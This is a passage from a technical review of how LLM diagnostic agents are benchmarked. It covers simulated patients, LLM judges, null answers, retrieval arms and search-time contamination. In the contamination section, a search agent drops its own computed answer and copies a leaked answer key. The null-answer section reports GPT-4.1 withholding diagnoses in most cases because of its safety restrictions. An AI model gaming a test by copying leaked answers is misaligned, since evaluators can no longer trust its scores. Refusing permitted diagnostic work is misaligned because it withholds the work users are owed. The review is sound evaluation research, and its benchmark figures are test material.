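Tool calls count toward the turn limit, just as questions to the patient do, so an agent that makes five searches has 15 turns left for the patient and the test results. If its accuracy falls, the search results may have been unhelpful, or they may have been helpful but less useful than the questions they replaced. Giving tool calls a separate allowance would distinguish these two explanations.

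The model that plays the patient also affects the score. GPT-4 as the doctor scored 52% with GPT-4 as the patient, 48% with GPT-3.5 and 46% with Mixtral. GPT-3.5 often repeated the doctor's question, whereas GPT-4 volunteered new details. The 6-point range is about 13 of the 215 cases. Other benchmarks may be less sensitive to the patient model. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) reports 30%, 31% and 29% for one doctor model with three patient models, on 100 cases. Still, scores from separate papers are hard to compare when the supporting models differ. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for the patient, measurement and moderator roles, while Schmidgall and colleagues used GPT-4 as the patient and measurement agent in their main comparison.

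The simulation can also omit facts by mistake. Three physicians who co-wrote the AgentClinic paper rated 20 of its dialogues and gave the measurement agent 6.3 out of 10 for accuracy and realism. One comment was that it had returned only part of a blood count and no clotting-factor levels. If a doctor model misses a bleeding disorder because those results are missing, the error isn't evidence of poor judgment. Researchers can check for such faults before testing any tools. In the MIRA study, a physician compared the answers the simulated patient gave to original and reworded questions, and found them consistent in 99.4% of 622 pairs.

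Newer models still have difficulty gathering facts. In *ClinVerse* (2026), another simulated consultation, GPT-5.6-Luna performed best of the agents tested but did clearly worse than the full-information reference.

### Rules for matching a diagnosis

The simplest way to score a written diagnosis is to compare its text with the reference. An exact-match rule rejects "CAD" when the reference is "coronary artery disease", an example from *EarlyDx* (2026). A substring rule, which looks for the reference anywhere in the answer, would accept "pneumonia is unlikely" as a diagnosis of pneumonia. It also favors long answers, and an agent may write longer answers after reading web pages.

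*ClinicalBench* (2026) compares keyword scoring with a physician's judgment on 240 answers to questions about hospital records. The two agreed on 54.2%. Keyword scoring was too strict on 40.4% and too lenient on 5.4%, and most of its errors came from mistakes in the reference answers.

Some researchers accept a ranked list of possible diagnoses. Kim and colleagues counted a case as correct if the true diagnosis was among the model's first three suggestions. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* allows lists of up to ten. A longer list can only raise the score, so every arm needs the same limit. The limit also affects how much a tool appears to help. A search tool that moves the right disease from ninth place to second adds a correct case under a top-three rule but doesn't change top-one or top-ten accuracy.

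For written answers, many recent papers use an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether the diagnosis matches the reference diagnosis. Its decision depends on its instructions. AgentClinic asks its moderator whether the two diagnoses are the same disease, but gives it no rule for borderline cases. Under the rubric in *TrustMed-RL* (2026), two diagnoses do not match merely because they belong to the same family of diseases or affect the same part of the body. The prompt in *How to Evaluate Medical AI* (2025) accepts a diagnosis that is more specific than the reference, adds a stage to it, or is a laboratory sign of it. *Comparative analysis of large language models in clinical diagnosis* gives full credit for a related disease with the same mechanism and category.

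For the breathless woman with acute heart failure, a model might answer "heart failure", "cardiomyopathy" (disease of the heart muscle) or "raised BNP". The strict rubric could accept only "heart failure". The lenient prompt could accept "raised BNP", which is a test result rather than a diagnosis. Because a record-query tool returns that result directly, lenient scoring could give the tool arm credit for copying it out.

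### Checking the judge against clinicians

A judge's errors do not cancel out when researchers subtract one arm from another. The accuracy it reports is:

reported accuracy = (true accuracy × share of right answers accepted) + (true error rate × share of wrong answers accepted)

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If a tool raises true accuracy from 50% to 60%, the reported accuracies are 50% and 58%, so a 10-point gain appears as 8 points. The error is worse if the judge is more lenient with one arm. Suppose both arms are truly 60% accurate, but the judge accepts 20% of the tool arm's wrong answers because they come with convincing citations. The reported accuracies are then 58% without the tool and 62% with it, so a tool that made no difference appears to add 4 points.

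Kim and colleagues measured this kind of error on real diagnoses. Radiologists checked 140 verdicts from the study's judge, Llama-3-70B, and found 123 correct (88%; 95% confidence interval, 82% to 93%). The researchers then widened the error margins on all their accuracy figures to allow for the judge's mistakes. Other judges have done better. In the MIRA study, a physician who did not know the source of the answers agreed with the judge on 96.5% of 200 cases. In *DynamicDx* (2026), a human reviewer and a model gave the same grade to 65 of 71 final diagnoses (92%) from GPT-5.6-luna.

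Raw agreement can be misleading when most answers are right. If 90% are right, a judge that accepts everything agrees with clinicians 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The judge that accepts everything has a kappa of 0, and a perfect judge has a kappa of 1. Clinicians don't agree perfectly with each other either. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians rated the correctness of answers, and the average kappa between pairs of physicians was 0.61. The best of nine LLM judges reached 0.69 against the physicians' combined verdict, compared with 0.71 for an individual physician against the other physicians.

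The most detailed recent study of scoring diagnoses is Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues (2026), *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?*. Panels of two specialists diagnosed 300 cases from South African public hospitals, then scored 330 other diagnoses of the same patients, most of them made by AI models, on a scale from 1 to 5. Three 2025 models scored the same diagnoses, using the panel's diagnosis as the reference. Each model gave exactly the panel's score only 20% to 32% of the time, and when the scores differed, the model's was usually stricter. Other specialist panels that re-scored 30 of the diagnoses matched the original scores only slightly more often, 30% to 37% of the time. Even so, the three models' average scores ranked eight diagnostic systems in nearly the same order as the specialists' scores did. Averaged model scores are therefore better suited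 to finding which arm is more accurate than to measuring the size of the difference, unless researchers first calibrate them against specialists' scores.

Rouillard and colleagues found no sign that model judges favor their own answers, but Philipp and colleagues found that four of five models rated their own answers more favorably than judges from other model families did. A test of one tool normally uses the same backbone model in both arms, so any favoritism would tend to raise both scores. The risk of a distorted comparison is greater when the arms use different backbones, and using a judge from another developer reduces it.

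To validate a judge for a tool comparison, researchers can:

1. Write the matching rule, with examples of borderline pairs, before running the arms.
2. Draw a random sample of answers from every arm and remove anything that reveals the arm, such as citations.
3. Have two clinicians rate each answer independently. In *Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support*, pairs of clinicians chose between exact match, clinically equivalent, clinically related and incorrect, and only the first two counted as a match.
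4. Report wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers separately for each arm.
5. Keep the judge's model version and prompt the same for all arms.

A sample of difficult cases is also useful. In *TrustMed-RL*, two senior physicians reviewed 200 pairs of diagnoses on which the judges disagreed most. Reviewing such pairs is an efficient way to find flaws in a rubric, but the error rate on them is a poor estimate of the overall error rate.

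### Cases without an answer

A system sometimes gives no final diagnosis, which is called a null answer. Most benchmarks with a turn limit count null answers as wrong, so overall accuracy is the share of cases answered multiplied by accuracy on those cases.

GPT-4.1's score of 3.3% on AgentClinic's 120 journal cases is an extreme example. In the test by Liu and colleagues, it gave a diagnosis in only 8 cases and was right in 4. On the hard multiple-choice questions it did better than any other model without tools, so the 3.3% mostly reflects its failure to give a diagnosis. The researchers attribute this failure to the model's internal safety restrictions. MedGemma, a medical model from Google, did not reach a diagnosis in any AgentClinic case, although it too could answer multiple-choice questions.

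Now suppose a company builds an agent on GPT-4.1, gives it a search tool, and writes a harness that demands a diagnosis on the last turn. The first row below is the real result, and the others are invented:

| Arm | Cases answered | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as tested | 8 | 4 | 3.3% |
| GPT-4.1, answer required, no search | 120 | 30 | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, answer required, with search | 120 | 33 | 27.5% |

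Requiring an answer raised accuracy by almost 22 points, and search added another 2.5. A paper that left out the middle arm could attribute all 24 points to search.

Leaving null answers out of the calculation creates a different error. GPT-4.1 would score 50%, twice Llama-4's 25%, but its score would be based on eight cases that may have been unusually easy. It is better to report the number of null answers in each arm, accuracy over all cases, and accuracy on the cases answered.

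A study can fix this by using the same rule for committing to an answer in every arm. The prompt in *MedAction* (2026) requires the model to give its current best diagnosis on every turn, so there is always one to score. In Sanghvi and colleagues' system, the harness takes the diagnosis with the highest confidence if the consultation reaches turn 20. Some papers deliberately leave such rules out of the baseline. *Doctorina MedBench* (2026) describes its GPT-5 reference arm as having no stopping policy, no structured output format and no equivalent tools, and cautions that this arm doesn't show the best GPT-5 could do.

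A drawback of forcing an answer is that declining to guess may be the right decision outside the benchmark. Researchers who want to credit a model for declining can let it answer "uncertain" in both arms and report how often it does so in each.

### When one reference diagnosis is not enough

Every method described so far assumes that the reference diagnosis is correct and that no other answer is acceptable. Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) object in *Challenges of Single-Reference Benchmarks for Clinical Reasoning* that this kind of scoring can penalize a well-reasoned alternative and reward a poorly reasoned answer that matches the reference. They cite a study in which 12 Japanese expert boards reviewed the same 50 simulated cancer cases and agreed with the consensus recommendation only 62% of the time on average.

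That evidence concerns the choice of treatment, where patients' preferences matter and several options may be reasonable. Zhou and colleagues accept a single reference answer for narrow diagnostic questions with a stable standard. A pathologist can usually determine whether a patient has appendicitis, for example. The objection is stronger when doctors made the reference diagnosis from incomplete evidence. In Rouillard and colleagues' study, specialists disagreed with the diagnosis recorded on the ward in 137 of 300 cases. This overstates the usual rate of disagreement, since the researchers chose 54% of the cases for review because every AI model had scored poorly against the ward diagnosis.

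Mistakes in the reference diagnoses that are unrelated to the study arms mainly lower the highest score a model can reach and shrink the measured gain from tools. Other mistakes can favor a tool, for example when a record query returns the ward doctor's wrong opinion and the model repeats it, matching the same mistake in the reference.

Several scoring methods give credit for more than one answer. *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports both exact accuracy and an approximate accuracy that also counts answers from a list of accepted alternatives. *MTDiag* (2026) proposes partial credit based on ICD-10, the international system of disease codes, in which related diseases have similar codes. A model that identifies a heart attack but not the blocked artery would lose fewer points than one that diagnoses something else.

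Zhou and colleagues propose scoring the reasoning too. In their rubric, at least two trained clinicians give 0 to 2 points in each of six areas: gaps in the information, evidence, alternatives, risks and uncertainty, the patient's preferences, and safety. A model fails the case if it makes an unsafe recommendation or invents evidence, whatever its total score. This rubric suits open-ended advice, but it complicates a test of search, because a model with search may earn more points for evidence than one without, even if both make the same diagnoses. The rubric score should therefore be reported alongside diagnostic accuracy, not instead of it.

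A less expensive check is to have specialists review only the cases where the two arms gave different diagnoses. They decide whether each diagnosis is defensible on the available evidence, without knowing which arm produced it. Cases with the same diagnosis in both arms can't affect the accuracy gain, provided the scoring is consistent.

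## Measuring the gain from web and literature search

Because both arms of a search test have the same facts about the patient, any gain should come from general medical knowledge that the backbone lacks or fails to recall. Several steps have to work before that knowledge affects the diagnosis, and an accuracy score alone doesn't show which step failed.

### From query to diagnosis

Wind, Sopa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models*, tested two search systems on written radiology questions. The simpler one works as follows:

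1. Query: GPT-3.5-turbo picks up to five keywords from the question, and the system uses them to fetch articles from Radiopaedia, a peer-reviewed online reference.
2. Ranking: the system cuts the articles into overlapping passages of 1,000 tokens. A second program turns the question and each passage into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The system keeps the three passages whose lists are closest to the question's.
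3. Reading: the three passages go into the backbone's prompt with the question.
4. Use: the backbone weighs the passages against what it already knows, then answers.

Each step can fail separately. For the 71-year-old woman with heart failure, the query "breathlessness" might return only articles on asthma. A better query might find an article that explains BNP, but the ranking could put it fourth, so the backbone never receives it. If the backbone receives the article and still answers "pneumonia", the last step has failed.

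An agent writes its own queries and can try again after a poor result, but it can also search badly. In *CP-Env*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that some models wrote queries so complicated that PubMed, the main index of medical literature, returned nothing relevant.

### Four arms that locate a failure

| Arm | Realism | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | Low, if the finished system will have search | High |
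| Fixed collection of documents | Moderate, because the collection may be cleaner or less complete than the web | High, because the same query returns the same passages |
| Live web | High | Low, because results change between runs |
| Right passage supplied by hand | Low, because nobody knows in advance which passage a real patient's case requires | High, once clinicians have chosen the passages |

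Suppose a model correctly diagnoses 60% of cases without retrieval, 63% with a fixed collection, 64% with the live web and 76% when given the right passage. The model can use the right passage when it has it, so most of the possible gain is lost in the query or the ranking, and a better search engine might help. If the model scored only 62% with the right passage, a better search engine would be of little use, because the model either learned the material in training or cannot apply it.

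The supplied passage can give away the answer. If researchers give the model an article on heart failure because the reference diagnosis is heart failure, the choice of article is a strong hint. In a fairer test, researchers supply passages of similar length on several plausible diseases, including the correct one.

Live search is harder to repeat. A query can return different results a week later because the search engine has updated its index or ranking, or someone has edited a page. Researchers can reduce this problem by running all arms over the same days, and can measure the remaining variation by repeating the live arm several times. They should also save each query, its date and the full text of every page the model opened, so that another backbone can be given the same pages. This tests how well the second backbone reads and uses the pages, but not how well it searches, since it might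 have written different queries.

The measured gain from search also depends on the age of the cases. A model may already have learned everything needed to answer an old examination question. Search helps more when the diagnosis depends on something published after the model's training ended, so a benchmark without such cases can understate the value of search.

### AgentMed and live web search

Zhang, Qian and colleagues, in *AgentMed*, tested OpenAI's 2025 models on 198 diagnosis cases from MedXpertQA. Each case has at least one medical image, such as a scan, a heart tracing or a photograph, and the model must name the disease without a list of options. Six models have scores both with and without web search:

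| Model | Correct without search | Correct with search | Accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Auto | 55 | 40 | −7.6 points |
| GPT-5 Fast | 50 | 43 | −3.5 points |
| GPT-5 Thinking mini | 41 | 55 | +7.1 points |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 55 | 65 | +5.1 points |
| GPT-5 Pro | 62 | 78 | +8.1 points |
| GPT-4o | 53 | 51 | −1.0 point |

The average gain of 1.3 points doesn't describe any of the six versions well. Search helped the three versions that always reason at length before answering and hurt the other three. Perhaps a model needs that reasoning to evaluate search results. Some of the differences may also be due to chance, since each amounts to 16 cases or fewer.

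The result for Thinking mini depends heavily on the baseline. It has a second score without search, 57 correct under a setting labelled "quick", which is two more than its score with search. The two baselines differ by 16 cases, as many as the largest gain from search, so a setting that seems minor can change the score as much as search does.

Wind and colleagues point out that GPT-5 sends queries to different underlying models depending on the task. If turning on search changed which model answered, GPT-5 Auto's 15-case loss would not be the effect of search on a single model.

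Three other scores on the leaderboard cannot be used to calculate a gain. Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that searches at length and writes a report, was tested on only 79 cases and got 19 right (24.1%). This score is not comparable with the others because those 79 cases may be easier or harder than the full set. Scoring the other models on the same 79 cases would allow a comparison. ChatGPT Agent got 61 of 198 right and o3-Pro with search got 66, but neither has a matching score without tools.

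These cases are a demanding test of search because they include images, which a model that searches in words must first interpret. If it mistakes fluid around the lungs for pneumonia, even a good search will return pages about pneumonia. MedXpertQA is also public, so a live search may find the test questions (search-time contamination), which could inflate the gains.

### The same retrieved text for 25 models

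The main system that Wind and colleagues tested, RaR, was designed for multiple-choice questions and does more work before the backbone receives any input. GPT-4o-mini plans one investigation for each answer option, searches Radiopaedia up to four times per option, and writes a report with the evidence for and against each one. The backbone then reads the report and chooses an answer. All 25 backbones received the same report for each question, so differences between them cannot come from what the search found.

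Average accuracy on the test's 104 questions was 67% without retrieval, 69% with the simpler system and 75% with RaR. The averages below show how the gain varied with model size, measured in parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They are calculated from the number of questions each model got right.

| Models | No retrieval | Simpler system | RaR | Gain from RaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 small (up to 8 billion parameters) | 52.5% | 56.9% | 63.9% | +11.4 points |
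| 7 mid-sized (about 17 to 123 billion) | 70.6% | 72.0% | 78.0% | +7.4 points |
| 6 large (probably over 200 billion) | 80.4% | 80.4% | 83.5% | +3.0 points |
| 4 trained further on medical text | 66.6% | 67.3% | 75.2% | +8.7 points |

The large models gained least, and the paper suggests that they already had most of the information Radiopaedia could provide. They also had fewer errors to correct. RaR removed 24% of the small models' errors, 25% of the mid-sized models' and 16% of the large models', so the groups differ less by this measure than in percentage points gained. Results also varied among the large models. With RaR, DeepSeek-V3 answered 10 more questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 7 more, while DeepSeek-R1 answered 2 fewer. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of how much a current model would gain.

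The gain may not all come from retrieval. GPT-4o-mini wrote the reports, so a small backbone could benefit from that model's reasoning as well as from the articles it found. A further arm could separate the two effects by having GPT-4o-mini write the same kind of report without searching.

The simpler system has a different confound. Its prompt gave the backbone the option of answering "don't know", while the prompt without retrieval did not. Any such answer would count against retrieval.

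A radiologist judged whether each report was relevant, rejecting any that contained incorrect or off-topic content. Only 48 of the 104 reports passed. On those questions, average accuracy rose from 68% to 81%. The overall figures imply that it rose by only about 3 points on the other 56, from roughly 66% to 69%. Since the irrelevant reports also made the prompt longer, this difference suggests that most of the gain came from the reports' content rather than from the added length. The evidence is weaker than a placebo arm would provide, because the questions with relevant reports may differ from the rest in other ways.

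The paper reports that, on average, models had a relevant report but still gave a wrong answer on 9% of all 104 questions. Out of the 48 questions with relevant reports, the failure rate was about 20%. GPT-5 failed on 3 of the 48, and the smallest model failed on 27.

Wind and colleagues also tested whether the reports helped a human reader. A radiologist with seven years' experience got 53 of the 104 questions right unaided, then 71 when answering them again with the reports. This gain of 18 questions was larger than that of all but one of the 25 models, so the reports evidently contained useful information.

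However, the radiologist always took the test unaided first, so the second attempt might have gone better even without the reports, although the radiologist never saw the correct answers. A stronger design would use several radiologists and give each of them reports for a different half of the questions. On a second set of 65 examination questions, the radiologist improved from 74% to 85%, which was not statistically significant, and the models' average rose from 81% to 88%.

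### When the model decides whether to search

In AgentClinic's simulated consultations, the doctor model can search two collections by writing a command. One contains 18 medical textbooks. The other, labelled "web", contains PubMed articles, Wikipedia pages and StatPearls, a reference for health professionals. Schmidgall and colleagues describe this second source as a database, so it is closer to a fixed collection than to the live web.

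Web retrieval helped GPT-4 more than any other tool tested, raising its score to 43.9%. Every tool lowered GPT-3.5's score, and the textbooks lowered it most, with a reported "27.1% drop". GPT-3.5 scored about 37% elsewhere in the paper, so the drop could be about 10 percentage points if the figure is relative, or 27 if it is absolute.

The scores with and without a tool should both come from AgentClinic's figure on tools, because the baselines there differ from those in the paper's main comparison of models. GPT-4 scored 51.6% in the main comparison, nearly 8 points higher than it scored with web retrieval. Yet the paper describes the web retrieval result as an improvement, so GPT-4's baseline in the tool experiment must have been lower. Llama 3 gained most from a notebook that it kept from one patient to the next, which raised its score by 19.7 points, or 92% of its starting score, to 41.1%.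 Its baseline was therefore 21.4%, not the 19.0% in the main comparison.

CP-Env also leaves the decision to the model. It simulates a patient's whole route through a hospital, from triage to final diagnosis, and offers PubMed, Wikipedia and a meeting with simulated specialists. Zhu and colleagues counted how often nine models called these tools. Five of them show the pattern:

| Model | Correct diagnosis among first three | Tool calls per consultation |
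|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44.8% | Almost none |
| Llama-4 Scout | 39.7% | 0.70 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 35.4% | 0.88 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 29.6% | 0.03 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 17.4% | 0.04 |

The best model, GPT-5, and the weakest models seldom used the tools, while those in between used them most. Zhu and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 already had the knowledge it needed and that the weakest models failed to identify when they needed a tool. They conclude that the way to improve mid-sized models is better tool use, and that the best models may gain more from better reasoning.

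Counting tool calls can't show whether those explanations are right. The models differ in size, training and other ways, any of which could affect both their accuracy and how often they search. The count also combines different tools. On average, GLM-4.5-Air made 0.69 of its 0.88 calls to the specialist meeting, so it rarely searched the literature.

Comparing the cases where a model searched with those where it didn't can also mislead, because a model may search mainly when a case is hard. Suppose a model searches in 100 hard cases but not in 100 easy ones. It gets 90% of the easy cases right and 50% of the hard ones, where it would have scored 40% without search. Search would appear to lower accuracy by 40 percentage points, when it raises accuracy on the hard cases by 10. Running every case twice with the same model, once with search available and once without, avoids this problem.

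### How search turns right answers wrong

The accuracy gain is the number of wrong answers that search corrects minus the number of right answers that it spoils, divided by the number of cases. Many papers report only the difference. Wind and colleagues report how many questions each model got wrong without retrieval and right with RaR, which is enough to calculate the other number:

spoiled = correct without retrieval + corrected − correct with retrieval

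| Model | Corrected | Spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 27 | 7 | +20 |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 16 | 12 | +4 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 8 | 7 | +1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6 | 8 | −2 |
| o3 | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| GPT-5 | 7 | 0 | +7 |

Across the 25 models, RaR corrected about 15 wrong answers per model and made about 7 correct answers wrong. GPT-4-turbo gained only one correct answer overall, because RaR corrected 8 of its answers and made 7 others wrong. In a hospital, these changes would matter despite the small net gain, because the new errors may affect different patients or involve more dangerous diseases than the corrected ones.

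A distracting passage, one on the right general topic that leads to the wrong disease, can spoil an answer. A search about the breathless woman might return a detailed page on blood clots in the lungs, which also cause breathlessness. Even if the page is accurate, the model may give it too much weight simply because it is there. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* shows that documents on unrelated subjects can also do harm. Prompting the model to rely on the retrieved text increases the risk, since the model may then set aside correct knowledge of its own.

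Anchoring is a related error, also seen in doctors, in which an early impression influences later judgments too much. If a model's first guess is a blood clot in the lungs, it may search for "signs of a blood clot in the lungs" and find a page that lists breathlessness. Breathlessness doesn't distinguish a clot from heart failure, but the model now has a citation for its first guess. RaR reduces this risk by investigating every answer option, but a system for real patients would first have to draw up its own list of possible diseases.

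Researchers can test for distraction and anchoring with cases that the model gets right without search. They test for distraction by adding an accurate passage about a similar but incorrect disease and counting how many answers change. They test for anchoring by giving the model the same passages in two orders. The model is anchoring if its diagnosis often matches whichever disease came first.

Some answers would change even without search, because a model can give different diagnoses on two identical runs or after a small change in the prompt. RaR's developers used settings meant to make each model's output repeatable, but these don't prevent changes caused by the prompt. A placebo arm shows how many right answers become wrong when the added text has no medical content. Researchers can compare that number with how many become wrong when real search results are added.

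### Pooled estimates

In a meta-analysis of retrieval across clinical tasks, not just diagnosis, the pooled odds ratio was 1.35 (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.53). Converting this ratio to a gain in accuracy requires knowing the model's accuracy without retrieval. Odds are the number of successes per failure, so a model with 60% accuracy has odds of 1.5. Multiplying by 1.35 gives odds of about 2.03, or 67% accuracy, a gain of 7 points. For a model that starts at 90%, the same odds ratio gives a gain of only 2.4 points.

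In another meta-analysis, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases*, augmented systems put the correct disease first in 52.5% of cases, compared with 35.4% for language models alone. This pooled difference does not measure the accuracy gained by adding a tool, because the two groups consist of different systems rather than the same backbone models with and without a tool. The "augmented" group also includes agents and models with extra training, as well as systems that use retrieval.

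The benchmarks in that analysis also varied in difficulty. The accuracy of language models on their own fell by about 5.8 points for every 10-point rise in the share of extremely rare diseases, so a group of systems tested on easier sets would look better for that reason alone. The analysis had an I² of 99.6%, meaning that nearly all the variation between results reflects real differences between systems and tests rather than chance. Wu also notes, in a 2026 review of how researchers evaluate retrieval in health care, that inconsistent methods limit comparison across studies. For someone deciding whether to add search to a particular model, a paired test of that model on suitable cases is more informative than either pooled figure.

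## Checking whether search found the answer key

Many benchmarks have their questions and answers on the public web, where an agent with live search can find them. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) gave the first formal account of this problem. Search-time contamination happens when a search during the test returns material from the test, so the agent can copy an answer it should have worked out.

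Training-data contamination is an older problem, in which a model has already seen the test questions during training. It tends to distort a comparison of tools in the opposite direction from finding the answer key through search. A model can use a memorized answer with search on or off, so memorization raises both scores. This leaves less room for the tool to improve the score and usually shrinks the measured gain. An answer page found during the test raises only the score with search on, which inflates the gain.

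New questions protect better against memorized answers than against answers found by search. A model whose training data ends in June can't have memorized a case published in August, but an agent that searches in September can find it.

Training-data contamination is also harder to confirm than search-time contamination, where an agent's log can list every page it opened. *LiveMedBench* (2026) found that 84% of 38 models scored lower on cases that appeared after their training data ended, and it presents this as proof of contamination. But *Test of Time*, by Zhang, Dev and colleagues, found that such a decline depends heavily on how the questions are written. Questions written by a language model and fill-in-the-blank questions taken from the same material produced very different patterns over time.

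### Blocking one website

Han and colleagues tested three search agents from the company Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) and two other general benchmarks, SimpleQA and GPQA. They checked the agents' logs for copies of the benchmarks on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. The agents retrieved such copies for about 3.4% of HLE questions, 1% of SimpleQA questions and 2% to 4% of GPQA questions. In one case, an agent calculated its own answer, found a different one in the dataset, and gave the dataset's answer.

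To test whether the leak helped, the researchers reran the leaked questions with Hugging Face blocked, since a high score alone could mean that those questions were easier than the rest. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. Even if that means 15 percentage points, the effect on the overall HLE score is only about half a point, because few questions leaked.

Leaks probably came from other sources besides Hugging Face. Scores on HLE and SimpleQA fell when the researchers limited the search to pages published before each benchmark's release. Later pages had evidently helped, and some may have discussed or copied the questions.

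### Three kinds of leak

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked for leaks on six medical benchmarks. Their main experiments used Tongyi Deep Research, an openly available agent from the Chinese company Alibaba that records every query, page and reasoning step. They distinguish three kinds of leak:

| Kind of leak | What the agent retrieves | How the researchers detect it |
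|---|---|---|
| Benchmark metadata leakage | A search result whose web address points to a benchmark or a site with exam questions | Matching the address against a list of patterns |
| Question-context leakage | A page with the wording or source of the question, but not the answer | Measuring the longest stretch of text that the page and the question share, as a fraction of the question's length |
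| Explicit answer leakage | A page with both the question and the correct answer | Asking an LLM judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, to compare the page with the question and the reference answer |

Suppose the case of the 71-year-old woman with breathlessness were an examination question. A flashcard site among the search results would be metadata leakage. A forum post that quoted the question and asked for help would be question-context leakage, and a flashcard that gave the answer, "acute heart failure", would be explicit answer leakage.

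Metadata leakage is only weak evidence that search found the answer key. The patterns match any address containing "question", "quiz" or "test", so an ordinary article about a BNP blood test could match. On MedXpertQA, 41% of the questions had metadata leakage, but fewer than 1% had explicit answer leakage. The patterns can also miss sites that the researchers did not think to include.

The judge for explicit answers is much stricter. It counts a page only if the page repeats long passages of the question word for word and gives the correct answer alongside them. A page about a similar patient with a different age or blood result does not count.

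The researchers compared the judge's decisions with human ones. On MedQA, 37 of the 39 search steps it flagged were real leaks, a precision of 94.9%. On 160 questions from Medbullets, a set of practice questions for medical licensing exams, its precision was 100% and its recall (the share of real leaks it found) was 83.3%. That recall figure is based on at most 12 real leaks, because the judge flagged only 10 steps in all of Medbullets.

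In the logs, explicit answers strongly affected the agent's accuracy. On MedMCQA, its provisional answer was correct in 19% of cases when the agent opened a page with the answer and in 79% one step later. Some of the pages list the options in a different order from the benchmark, which misled the agent until it had reasoned for another step or two. Metadata leakage did not produce a similar jump in accuracy.

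### What search added on six benchmarks

Tongyi Deep Research is a version of the language model Qwen3-30B-A3B that Alibaba trained further to do research. Wang and colleagues tested the original model, the agent with search turned off, and the agent with search turned on:

| Benchmark | Original model | Agent, search off | Agent, search on | Gain from search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 83.58% | 89.00% | 91.28% | 2.28 points |
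| MMLU (medical subjects) | 89.72% | 91.96% | 94.86% | 2.90 points |
| Medbullets | 67.45% | 73.15% | 76.17% | 3.02 points |
| HLE-149 | 12.75% | 15.44% | 24.83% | 9.39 points |
| MedXpertQA | 21.80% | 28.45% | 40.61% | 12.16 points |
| MedMCQA | 70.27% | 72.47% | 87.34% | 14.87 points |

HLE-149 consists of 149 checked biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. For MMLU and MedMCQA, the researchers left out the shorter half of the questions, which are more likely to need only a remembered fact.

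On MedXpertQA, the agent with search scored 18.8 points higher than the original model, but only 12.2 of those points came from search. The agent scored 6.6 points higher than the original model even with search off, most likely because of its extra training.

The gain also depends on the setup. In *DEEPMED*, a different group (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same agent on MedXpertQA. The agent scored 35.40% and a version of the original model scored 26.40%, a total gain of 9 points, which is about half the gain in the other paper. The papers may have used different search engines, prompts or versions of the original model, and *DEEPMED* gives no score for the agent with search off.

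### Removing the leaked questions

Wang and colleagues don't report the agent's score without the explicitly leaked questions. The last column below is a new calculation from their tables.

On MedXpertQA, the agent answered 995 of 2,450 questions correctly. Explicit answers leaked for 23 questions, and it got 17 of those right. Excluding those 23 questions, it answered 978 of 2,427 correctly, or 40.3%.

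| Benchmark | Leaked questions | Leaked questions answered correctly | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy without leaked questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 507 of 2,089 | 481 | 87.3% | 84.9% |
| HLE-149 | 3 of 149 | 3 | 24.8% | 23.3% |
| Medbullets | 9 of 298 | 8 | 76.2% | 75.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 23 of 2,450 | 17 | 40.6% | 40.3% |
| MMLU (medical subjects) | 42 of 544 | 41 | 94.9% | 94.6% |
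| MedQA | 34 of 1,273 | 33 | 91.3% | 91.1% |

The MedMCQA result is approximate because the paper's figures are slightly inconsistent. Its subgroups add up to 1,821 correct answers, just under what the overall accuracy implies, and calculating the result from the subgroup totals gives 84.7% instead of 84.9%.

To recalculate the gain from search, researchers would also have to remove the leaked questions from the search-off arm. The paper doesn't report that arm's score on them, but two assumptions give a rough range for how much the leaks added. If the agent would have done as well on the leaked questions without the leaks as it did on the others, the leaks added 2.4 of the 14.9 points gained on MedMCQA. If it would have done only as well as it did overall with search off, they added about 5.4 points. On MedXpertQA, the same assumptions give 0.3 and 0.4 of the 12.2 points gained. Even if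 the agent would have missed all 17 leaked questions it got right there, the leaks added only 0.7 points.

Most of the gain from search on these two benchmarks therefore did not come from the leaks the judge detected. Some of it may have come from leaks the judge missed, including pages that paraphrased the question.

### The estimate of 4%

Wang and colleagues state that contamination can inflate performance by up to 4%, which is more than any drop in the table above. They give HLE-149 as the example but don't show the calculation. The figure matches the difference between the agent's accuracy on the full set (24.83%) and its accuracy on the 77 questions with no metadata leakage (20.78%).

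This comparison is less certain because the 77 questions may be harder than the other 72. Only three of those 72 had an explicit answer leak, so leaked answers can explain only part of the difference. The difference also amounts to just six correct answers.

The same subtraction gives an implausible result on MedMCQA, the benchmark with the most leaked answers. The agent scored 87.34% overall and 90.24% on the questions with no metadata leakage, so contamination would seem to have lowered its accuracy by 2.9 points. A likely reason is that the agent searches longer on hard questions, so it has more chances to come across an exam site. Wang and colleagues say they assume the groups of questions are similarly difficult, but the MedMCQA result suggests they are not.

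Running the same questions again with the leaking pages blocked, as Han and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

### Frequent leaks with little effect

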